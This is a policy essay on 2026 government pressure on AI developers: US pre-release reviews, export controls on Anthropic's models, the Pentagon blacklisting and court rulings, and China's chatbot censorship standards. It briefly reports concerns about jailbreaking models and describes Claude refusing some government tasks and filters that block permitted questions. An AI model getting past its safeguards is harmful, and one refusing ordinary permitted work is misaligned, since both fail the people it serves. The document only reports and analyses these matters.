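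The 30-day limit has a similar gap. It covers only the period before a model is released to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long the model may then stay with them before its public release.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used one of those other laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them.

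The department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad. A company that sells over the internet cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

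According to Cyber Security News (2026), Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns that users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. The concern may well have been justified, but because one company's warning can set off a review, competitors could also misuse the process.

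Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners, then withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July. DW reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a condition of lifting the controls or whether Anthropic would have cooperated anyway.

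The episode lasted 18 days, and Anthropic had few legal ways to stop it. In 2018 Congress exempted most export control decisions from the general law that lets companies challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but courts seldom decide those that quickly.

This was technically a recall, not a pre-release review, because Anthropic had already launched Fable. But the difference hardly mattered to other developers about to launch a model, since they could see that the government could take it off the market by sending a letter.

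### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes OpenAI as saying that the government had requested the limited release and that the company had told officials who the partners were. Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch, and called the change "bad news".

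The review framework did not exist yet, because the order had given agencies until August to design it. OpenAI therefore had no published criterion for who could be a partner and no set end date for the preview. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) relayed an early July Financial Times report on talks between the government and AI companies about benchmarks, timelines and who could have access to advanced models. On 8 July, when the preview had lasted 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

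Officials asked for a restricted launch, knew the names of the partners, and decided when the restriction ended. The public record doesn't show whether they ever added or removed a partner, but the order would have allowed it, since companies and officials are meant to select the partners together. This evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than that of some critics, who concluded that the White House was now choosing who gets to use new models.

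The choice of partners could matter a good deal. A bank that gets a hacking-capable model three weeks early can find and repair its weaknesses before criminals have the same tool, an advantage that banks outside the group don't get. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledge that choosing partners gives officials "a lever to pick winners and losers". The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case, but under secret rules the public might never find out.

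### A framework that companies had to memorise

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day, officials showed it to staff from selected companies and told them the White House would not publish it. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so the companies in the process were "essentially relying on memory", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

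What is known of the framework's contents therefore comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access, and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge. This could make the review harder for one official to capture, but a company with a complaint may not know who made the decision.

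The framework exempts open-weight models, but the order has no such exemption. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the rules would mostly affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit anything. The exemption is odd as a security measure because officials cannot recall open-weight models after release. Its defenders can answer that open models were then less capable than the best closed ones, and that the exemption keeps one part of the industry free from government review.

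The exemption for open models may not last. A White House official told WIRED that open models would come under the framework once they matched the capabilities of Mythos and GPT-5.6, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). Some officials worried about a double standard, because businesses might avoid open models that lacked the government's implicit approval, even when they were cheaper. They also recognised that a test of up to 30 days could hold back the technology. A review that began with three companies could therefore spread to many more because customers treat it as a mark of quality, even if nobody intends to control the industry.

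The White House had still not released the framework by 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). By then the administration had added a separate accord on independent audits and internal controls. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A few days later he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It soon instructed the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

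On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

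As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for review before release, and no official has a general power to refuse permission. The government has a voluntary review under unpublished rules, voluntary pledges that the head of the intelligence services supervises, and an export control power, which it used once against a company's models before withdrawing the controls.

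### Is this licensing?

Critics on both the left and the right say the government is creating a de facto licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The Center for American Progress argues that although no single step is a licence, a company that watched the government remove Fable from the market in June will not feel free to decline a request in July. It calls the export controls an implicit threat against all future frontier models.

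Companies seem to see it much the same way. Ramkumar reported that executives have said bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Altman's remark about making "many changes" before one release suggests that the talks cover more than when the government gets access, though he may simply have thought the changes were good.

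This argument is weakest on the administration's motive. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration is punishing companies that do not comply with its requests, but the reported reason for the June letter was a security flaw, and Anthropic is not reported to have refused a review. The think tank concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A better test would be whether the government punished a developer that released a covered model after declining to submit it for review. No such case is publicly known.

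Other critics object that too little of the review is mandatory. Shortly before the cancelled signing in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president's movement urged him to require testing of advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued in Fortune (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian-led federal body to oversee frontier models. Anthropic also favours mandatory testing. After its own models had gone offline, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*,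 2026).

The complaint about coverage is a good one. A voluntary review mostly affects companies that sell to the government or fear its displeasure, and these are probably not the most reckless ones. It does nothing about a developer that doesn't care what the government thinks. The final text also lacked any process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The complaints about coverage and licensing are compatible, because the review can be hard for Anthropic to refuse even if another developer can easily ignore it.

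The third reading treats early access as ordinary security cooperation. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell its maker first and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. Giving defenders a few weeks with a model that finds thousands of such flaws follows the same logic. Frazier and Rozenshtein called the May draft about as modest an intervention as the government could write, and most of it concerned defending the government's own computers. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) similarly treats the order as a sign that such models may need closer coordination between government and industry, but adds that it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

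This reading fits the text of the order well but fits the events of June rather badly, because cooperation does not usually begin with one partner losing its product for 18 days. It also does not explain why the framework has to be secret. Classifying a hacking benchmark makes sense, because publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their models to the test. It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing which office conducts the review or how a company can appeal. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated two companies in June and July. Whether it also describes the system since August depends on what would happen to a company that refused.

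### Aviation and nuclear licensing

Congress could replace all this with a law that lists the criteria, sets a deadline and lets companies go to court. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified aircraft in roughly this way for decades, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed reactors.

| | FAA, new aircraft types | NRC, new reactors | Federal review of AI models, 2026 |
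|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Executive order, with export law in the background |
| Criteria | Published regulations | Published regulations | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework |
| Time taken | Usually 5 to 9 years | Almost 4 years for the Vogtle licences | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Challenge in court | Federal appeals court | Federal appeals court | No right to sue under the order |

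Both agencies are slow. But the FAA certifies an aircraft while its manufacturer is still designing and testing it, so the five to nine years are not all delay, and an airliner may then sell for decades. The NRC took from March 2008 to February 2012 to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but the first entered commercial operation only in July 2023, so construction took far longer than licensing. Even so, NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application for design approval. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC issued its final rule certifying the design in January 2023. A review that long would in effect ban any AI model.

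The record on political interference is mixed, and the best-documented case concerns nuclear waste. In 2008 the Department of Energy applied for a licence to store waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The statute gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) three years to decide, with a possible fourth. Barack Obama and Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader from Nevada, had both campaigned against the project. In October 2010 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, who had once worked for Reid, told the staff to wind down the review. The agency's inspector general found that Jaczko had told some fellow commissioners more about the plan than others.

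In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume its review, writing that the commission was "simply flouting the law". The staff finished their safety report in January 2015, but Congress had stopped funding the review, and ten years later the commission still had not decided. The politicians who opposed the site got what they wanted even though the statute set a firm deadline and the court enforced it. The statute did make the interference visible, because an inspector general and a court could both compare the chairman's conduct with a written duty, a comparison nobody could have made for OpenAI's 12 days.

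Politicians also interfere to speed up regulators' decisions. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, although the commission had been independent by law for half a century and a president may remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

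The FAA's most serious failure was too little control. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A House committee later blamed, among other things, "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The clearest recent attempt to use aircraft certificates for political leverage came from outside the agency, when Trump threatened in January 2026 to decertify Canadian-made aircraft unless Canada approved several Gulfstream jets. Critics of AI licensing worry about this kind of bargaining, since aircraft certificates are supposed to depend on safety.

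Neither agency's history offers an obvious example of a president using licences to bring a whole industry under personal control. That counts against the stronger versions of the control claim, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Reactors don't communicate with voters as AI models do, and there is little to gain politically from withholding approval of a wing. The published standards for both also rest on decades of engineering, so an official who rejects a sound wing has to dispute measurements. AI has no comparable standards. A statute that let officials block any model with an "unreasonable" risk would leave them nearly as free as they were in June and give them a permanent power.

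### A statute or a telephone call

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the government gets access to models even without a settled process, but through back channels and on terms it sets case by case, so opponents of the May draft were not choosing freedom from government. They add that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House without a process would improvise one under pressure and probably overreach. Their article appeared on 26 May. The letter to Anthropic followed 17 days later, when the process was still only a plan, and it looks like a fairly mild example of what they predicted.

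An opponent of licensing can reply that improvised pressure has merits: it is embarrassing to use, it depends on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and it can disappear quickly, as the export controls did. A licensing statute would apply to every developer, including start-ups that have no government contracts to lose, and would remain in force under the next president. Officials with a legal veto could also still pressure companies informally, so companies would face both the formal power and the informal pressure.

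This reply is right about broad licensing. It is less persuasive against a narrow statute, because much depends on whether the law replaces the informal powers or adds to them. If Congress created a careful review but left export law unchanged, an official who lost under the review could use export law instead, and the review's published criteria would mostly constrain officials already inclined to follow them. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and access to the courts for any government restriction on an AI model "regardless of the authority used". It would also let Congress override a restriction.

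The effect of a review also depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. The FDA, the agency that the White House adviser had in mind in May, uses two rules. A company cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it, so an official who does nothing keeps the drug off the market. But a company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the agency orders a hold, which it must explain in writing. Under the second rule, an official cannot obtain anything from a company merely by waiting. Executive Order 14409 is closer to the second rule on paper, since the government's access lasts at most 30 days and nobody has to approve the release, but in practice OpenAI waited for approval.

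## Pressure on AI companies through laws not written for AI

In 2026, the US government used other old laws against an AI company before it used export law. Three months before the letter about Fable and Mythos, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under laws against sabotage because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models.

### Two limits and an ultimatum

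Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for the Pentagon by January 2026 and allowed even offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI decides to kill without a human. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

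In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's abilities in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon saw the issue as who decides what the military does. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it.

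Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since using the act would imply that Anthropic is essential to national security, while the label implies that it is a danger.

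Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same day, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei emailed him "I think we are very close here" about the latest draft of the contract.

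### What Congress wrote these laws for

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950. Dwarkesh Patel notes that Harry Truman wanted to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. The act lets a president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, and it might well have failed. The act's regulations generally let a supplier turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and it is unclear whether a president could use the act to make a company rewrite those terms or retrain a model. Truman seized the steel mills on his own claimed authority, rather than under the act, when a strike threatened them in April 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

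Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had already used the act to require developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The Pentagon relied on two laws for the supply chain label, though Patel describes it as a single power from 2018. The laws have similar wording, but the small differences between them mattered a great deal. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

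| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to hear the challenge |
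| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction later that month and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from this warning. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic cannot access or update a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change the model, it has to supply a complete replacement, which the Pentagon tests first.

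The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The 2010 law did not authorise either measure.

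The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more deferential to the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the label while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

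In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing government tasks. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in it.

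Lin had read the same incidents differently. She noted that Amodei told the Pentagon, before any of the sanctions, that Anthropic did not object to that use. The refusals she examined occurred at a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The legal question in Washington was whether "manipulate" implies bad intent. The majority held that it does not, and that the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, calls the precedent troubling. The majority answered Anthropic's point that it cannot change an installed model by saying that the Pentagon will need newer versions and that Anthropic decides how to train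 them.

That answer has some force, because a company that retrains its product every few months has a continuing influence over it that a bolt manufacturer does not. But every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the official could label any of them a supply chain risk. A similarly broad reading of "relevant" in the Patriot Act removed the limits that word had set.

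Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the surrounding verbs, such as "sabotage", limited the act to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary, although Congress's words point to other threats.

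Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the Pentagon. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote the brief for the Pentagon's side, sets out the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure whether the technology will work. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker one for a label that also stops other contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Those contractors' systems could, however, fail in the same way as the Pentagon's own.

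The two courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile than their statutory ones. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. In its statutory ruling, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition, according to Bot Mutiny.

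On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The 2018 designation stands for now, so Anthropic cannot sell to the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. They can still use Claude for other customers. Anthropic says that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

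### What the dispute implies about AI laws

Patel signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but he concludes from the dispute that officials who stretch old laws this far would do worse with a law written to control AI.

Supporters of regulation can draw nearly the opposite lesson. The Pentagon did all this without an AI risk law, so refusing to pass one does not protect a country's companies from such pressure. Patel himself lists other ways a president could hurt an AI company. The government controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, and it enforces antitrust law. It could also make its contracts with the big technology companies depend, without saying so, on their dropping Anthropic as a customer or partner. He lists these to warn how much leverage the government already has, but they also make an AI law look like a smaller addition to that leverage.

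Suppose the chance that a president successfully coerces an AI company in the next ten years is 40 percent under existing laws. Even a modest gain in safety might justify an AI law that raised the chance to 42 percent, but it probably wouldn't justify one that raised it to 70 percent. The Anthropic dispute is good evidence that the chance under existing laws is well above zero, but weak evidence about how much an AI law would increase it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

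What officials do when an old law fails them can help show how much a new one would matter. Lin's ruling stopped the Pentagon from relying on the 2010 law, but it still had the 2018 act. That fits the view that officials already have many old statutes to use, so one more makes little difference. If the full D.C. Circuit overturns the other designation and officials find nothing to replace it, existing law would be more protective than it looked. Patel's argument would then be stronger, because a new statute might supply the power that the old ones lacked.

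Places that already have AI laws will also provide evidence. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the EU's enforcement powers since August 2026. If officials there pursue their corporate critics more often than other companies with similar safety records, that would support Patel's inference. Several years without such a case would count against it, but only slightly if no official had been tempted to punish a critic.

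How long companies hold out also matters. Anthropic kept its limits even after losing its Pentagon business. After export controls in June stopped all sales of two of its models, it promised to cooperate with the government, though perhaps voluntarily. A company may be able to hold out for months against a threat to some of its sales but only for weeks against a threat to all of them.

The reply to Patel seems right about transparency rules like California's, which give officials little to threaten companies with. But his inference is fairly persuasive as an argument against broad licensing. Licensing would reach all of a company's sales, as export controls can, and it would be a routine power that officials did not have to improvise or explain.

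### Hypocrisy, power and democracy

The dispute also led to a broader argument about whether people who want AI regulated were right to defend Anthropic. Rob Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has called for government oversight of frontier AI for years, replied to three of the critics in an episode recorded on 25 March.

Marc Andreessen made the charge of hypocrisy on Twitter, writing that everyone who had been in favour of government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin answers that this reduces a question with many parts to a single scale from less control to more. Someone can want safety standards for training frontier models and still object when officials try to force a company to allow mass surveillance. Similarly, he argues, someone who supported letting a fire chief close streets for public safety is not a hypocrite for complaining if the chief starts closing them at random and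 demanding bribes.

This refutes the charge of hypocrisy, but the fire chief is an awkward example for a supporter of regulation. The chief could demand bribes only because somebody had granted the power to close streets, and Patel objects to AI laws because they grant powers that can be abused in the same way. Cities still let fire chiefs close streets because fires are common and a chief who takes bribes is fairly easy to catch. To defend an AI law on the same grounds, a supporter would need to show that the risks are serious and that courts would notice the abuse in time.

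Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right to compare advances in AI to nuclear weapons, then a company building such AI is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate that. Thompson holds that international law ultimately depends on who is stronger, and he applies the same view to domestic politics. He concluded that the government would try to destroy Anthropic unless it accepted a subservient position.

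Wiblin thinks this may be a fair prediction of how powerful people behave, but objects that Thompson moves from predicting the behaviour to telling people to accept it. He also doubts that it explains this case. A government that saw AI companies as private nuclear powers would presumably worry about all of them and ask Congress for legislation, rather than single out the company that had done most to warn it and then sign a contract with a competitor. Patel adds that the Pentagon could have bought from half a dozen other developers, so it had no need to break this one.

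Wiblin's point about motive is strong for February 2026, and Lin's findings support it, but it may be less reassuring later. If AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, a future government might act on the motive Thompson describes, and it would have the Anthropic case as a precedent. Patel sees a limit to this pressure, because a technology company that depends on AI for everything it makes might give up a small Pentagon contract rather than its AI supplier.

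Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the argument from democracy. He asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a term that sounds harmless, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires somebody to judge who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Luckey thinks that judgment belongs to the government, but if the term is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in it.

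Wiblin grants that this is a reasonable ground for ending the contract. Patel says that as defence secretary he would probably have refused the deal himself. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to withdraw Starlink, his satellite internet service, from a war that Congress had not authorised. In Patel's view, no military could depend on a service with such a clause, even though the clause sounds fine. Wiblin replies that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the Pentagon off suddenly, and that the Pentagon then accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI.

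Wiblin has two further answers to Luckey. The weaker one cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants, but a poll does not authorise a company to set military policy. The better one is that "believing in democracy" can mean that elected leaders command the army, or that they may compel any citizen to work on whatever the leaders choose. Luckey's argument supports the first meaning, but punishing a company for declining to sell on the government's terms requires something closer to the second, which Wiblin associates with China and North Korea.

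### Public ownership

All these arguments assume a private company that can refuse government demands. Some proposals would change that by giving the state a share of the company. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in AI companies. The Trump administration has reportedly discussed taking equity in them or a share of their profits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who criticized the model reviews as de facto licensing, opposes both ideas.

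The main argument for a public stake in AI companies is that if AI takes over much of the work people now do, the profits will go to its owners, and a stake would give the public a share. The government's power over a company would depend on the terms of the stake. A share of the profits alone would give it no votes. Exactly half of the voting shares would let it block any decision that needs a majority, and one more share would let it choose the board. A board chosen by the government could have dropped Anthropic's limits at its next meeting, leaving no dispute for a court to hear.

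Even a non-voting stake gives the government a conflict of interest. If the government is entitled to half of a developer's profits, it loses $1 billion by enforcing a safety rule that costs the developer $2 billion. It also gains by reviewing a competitor's model slowly. People who fear weak regulation and people who fear political favouritism both have reason to dislike such stakes.

Recent deals in other industries suggest how the government might acquire such a stake. In August 2025 Trump demanded the resignation of the chief executive of Intel, the chipmaker. About two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government roughly 10 percent of its shares, but no board seat, largely in return for grants that Congress had created to build factories. Two months earlier the government had taken a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving its headquarters,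 although the government owns no ordinary stock. Neither deal needed a new law, so refusing to regulate AI would not rule out a similar deal with an AI company.

Some people want the government to go further for the sake of security. Patel quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it an "insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. Patel agrees that leaving this to private companies is strange, but he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. He writes that "nobody is qualified" for the job.

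### Limits on the power to punish

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, joined civil liberties groups in a brief supporting Anthropic. It argues that the government's power to punish AI companies needs its own limits. This position avoids much of the dispute between Patel and his critics, because such limits would be worth having whether or not Congress passes an AI safety law. It also answers part of Luckey's objection, because the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers and would lose only some of its means of hurting those it rejects.

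Both supply chain laws require the Pentagon to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record to show which ones it had considered, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that a clean break was quicker than examining each contractor's use of Claude. The two rulings suggest that a limit would help most here. Congress could require officials to explain in writing why not buying the product would be insufficient. It could also amend the 2018 act to use the 2010 definition, which refers to an "adversary" and under which a court has already ruled for Anthropic.

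## Rules on what AI systems may say

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with Claude. Governments also make demands about the answers everyone else gets from a model. China has gone furthest, and its chatbot rules are the clearest real example of the danger described in the control claim.

Chatbot providers have to enforce content rules indirectly. A newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, but a chatbot writes millions of answers a day, and nobody can read them all first. A provider can remove forbidden material from the training data, train the model to decline certain questions or give approved answers, block some questions before they reach the model, and screen the answers before users see them. It then tests the model on sample questions and retrains it if too many answers fail.

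All these filters make mistakes, and because forbidden questions are rare, most of the mistakes are permitted questions that get blocked. Suppose one question in 1,000 breaks the rule, and a filter blocks 95 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, it blocks 95 forbidden ones and 1,998 permitted ones, or about 21 permitted questions for every forbidden one.

The provider could loosen the filter, but it has little reason to. Suppose that answering a borderline question earns it one cent but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a suspension that would cost it $50 million. The expected loss is $50, or 5,000 times the gain, so the provider refuses even if its lawyers are almost sure the answer is legal. Critics of Germany's 2017 law on social media argued that it gave platforms the same incentive to delete posts. The problem is harder to see with chatbots. *What a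 Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who asked sees a refusal.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and may not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The same clause also bans content that promotes terrorism, obscene content and "fake and harmful information". Article 9 probably matters most to companies, because it holds the provider responsible as the producer of the content. Unlike a social network, a chatbot company therefore cannot say that a user wrote the offending content.

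A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and in serious cases officials can suspend the service. An earlier draft threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version dropped the fines and asked companies for effective measures instead of guaranteed results, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. These changes softened the rules, but suspension is a far more serious threat to a large company than a $14,000 fine.

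Before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the mainland public. Although the official term is a filing, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the process as government approval before release, so in practice it works as a licence.

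*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets out what the provider has to test. It has been in force since November 2025 and lists 31 risks in training data and answers. Eight come under violations of socialist values, and the others include discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy.

| What the provider checks | What the standard asks for |
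|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No use of a source if over 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Training data after filtering | At least 96% acceptable when people check 4,000 items |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| General test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly; 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 |
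| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 |

According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, a model meets the standard if it refuses at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 questions that it must refuse. The consultancy adds that the standard is formally a recommendation but becomes an obligation in practice when the regulator relies on it.

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because it requires a model to answer questions about China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". The regulator wants acceptable answers, so a chatbot that refuses all political questions should fail. A 2024 forerunner of the standard capped refusals of such questions at 5 percent. On paper, China's rules therefore penalise too much caution as well as too little. But providers still have more reason to be too cautious, because they risk a failed test if their model refuses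 too much and risk their business if it produces a widely shared insult to the party leadership.

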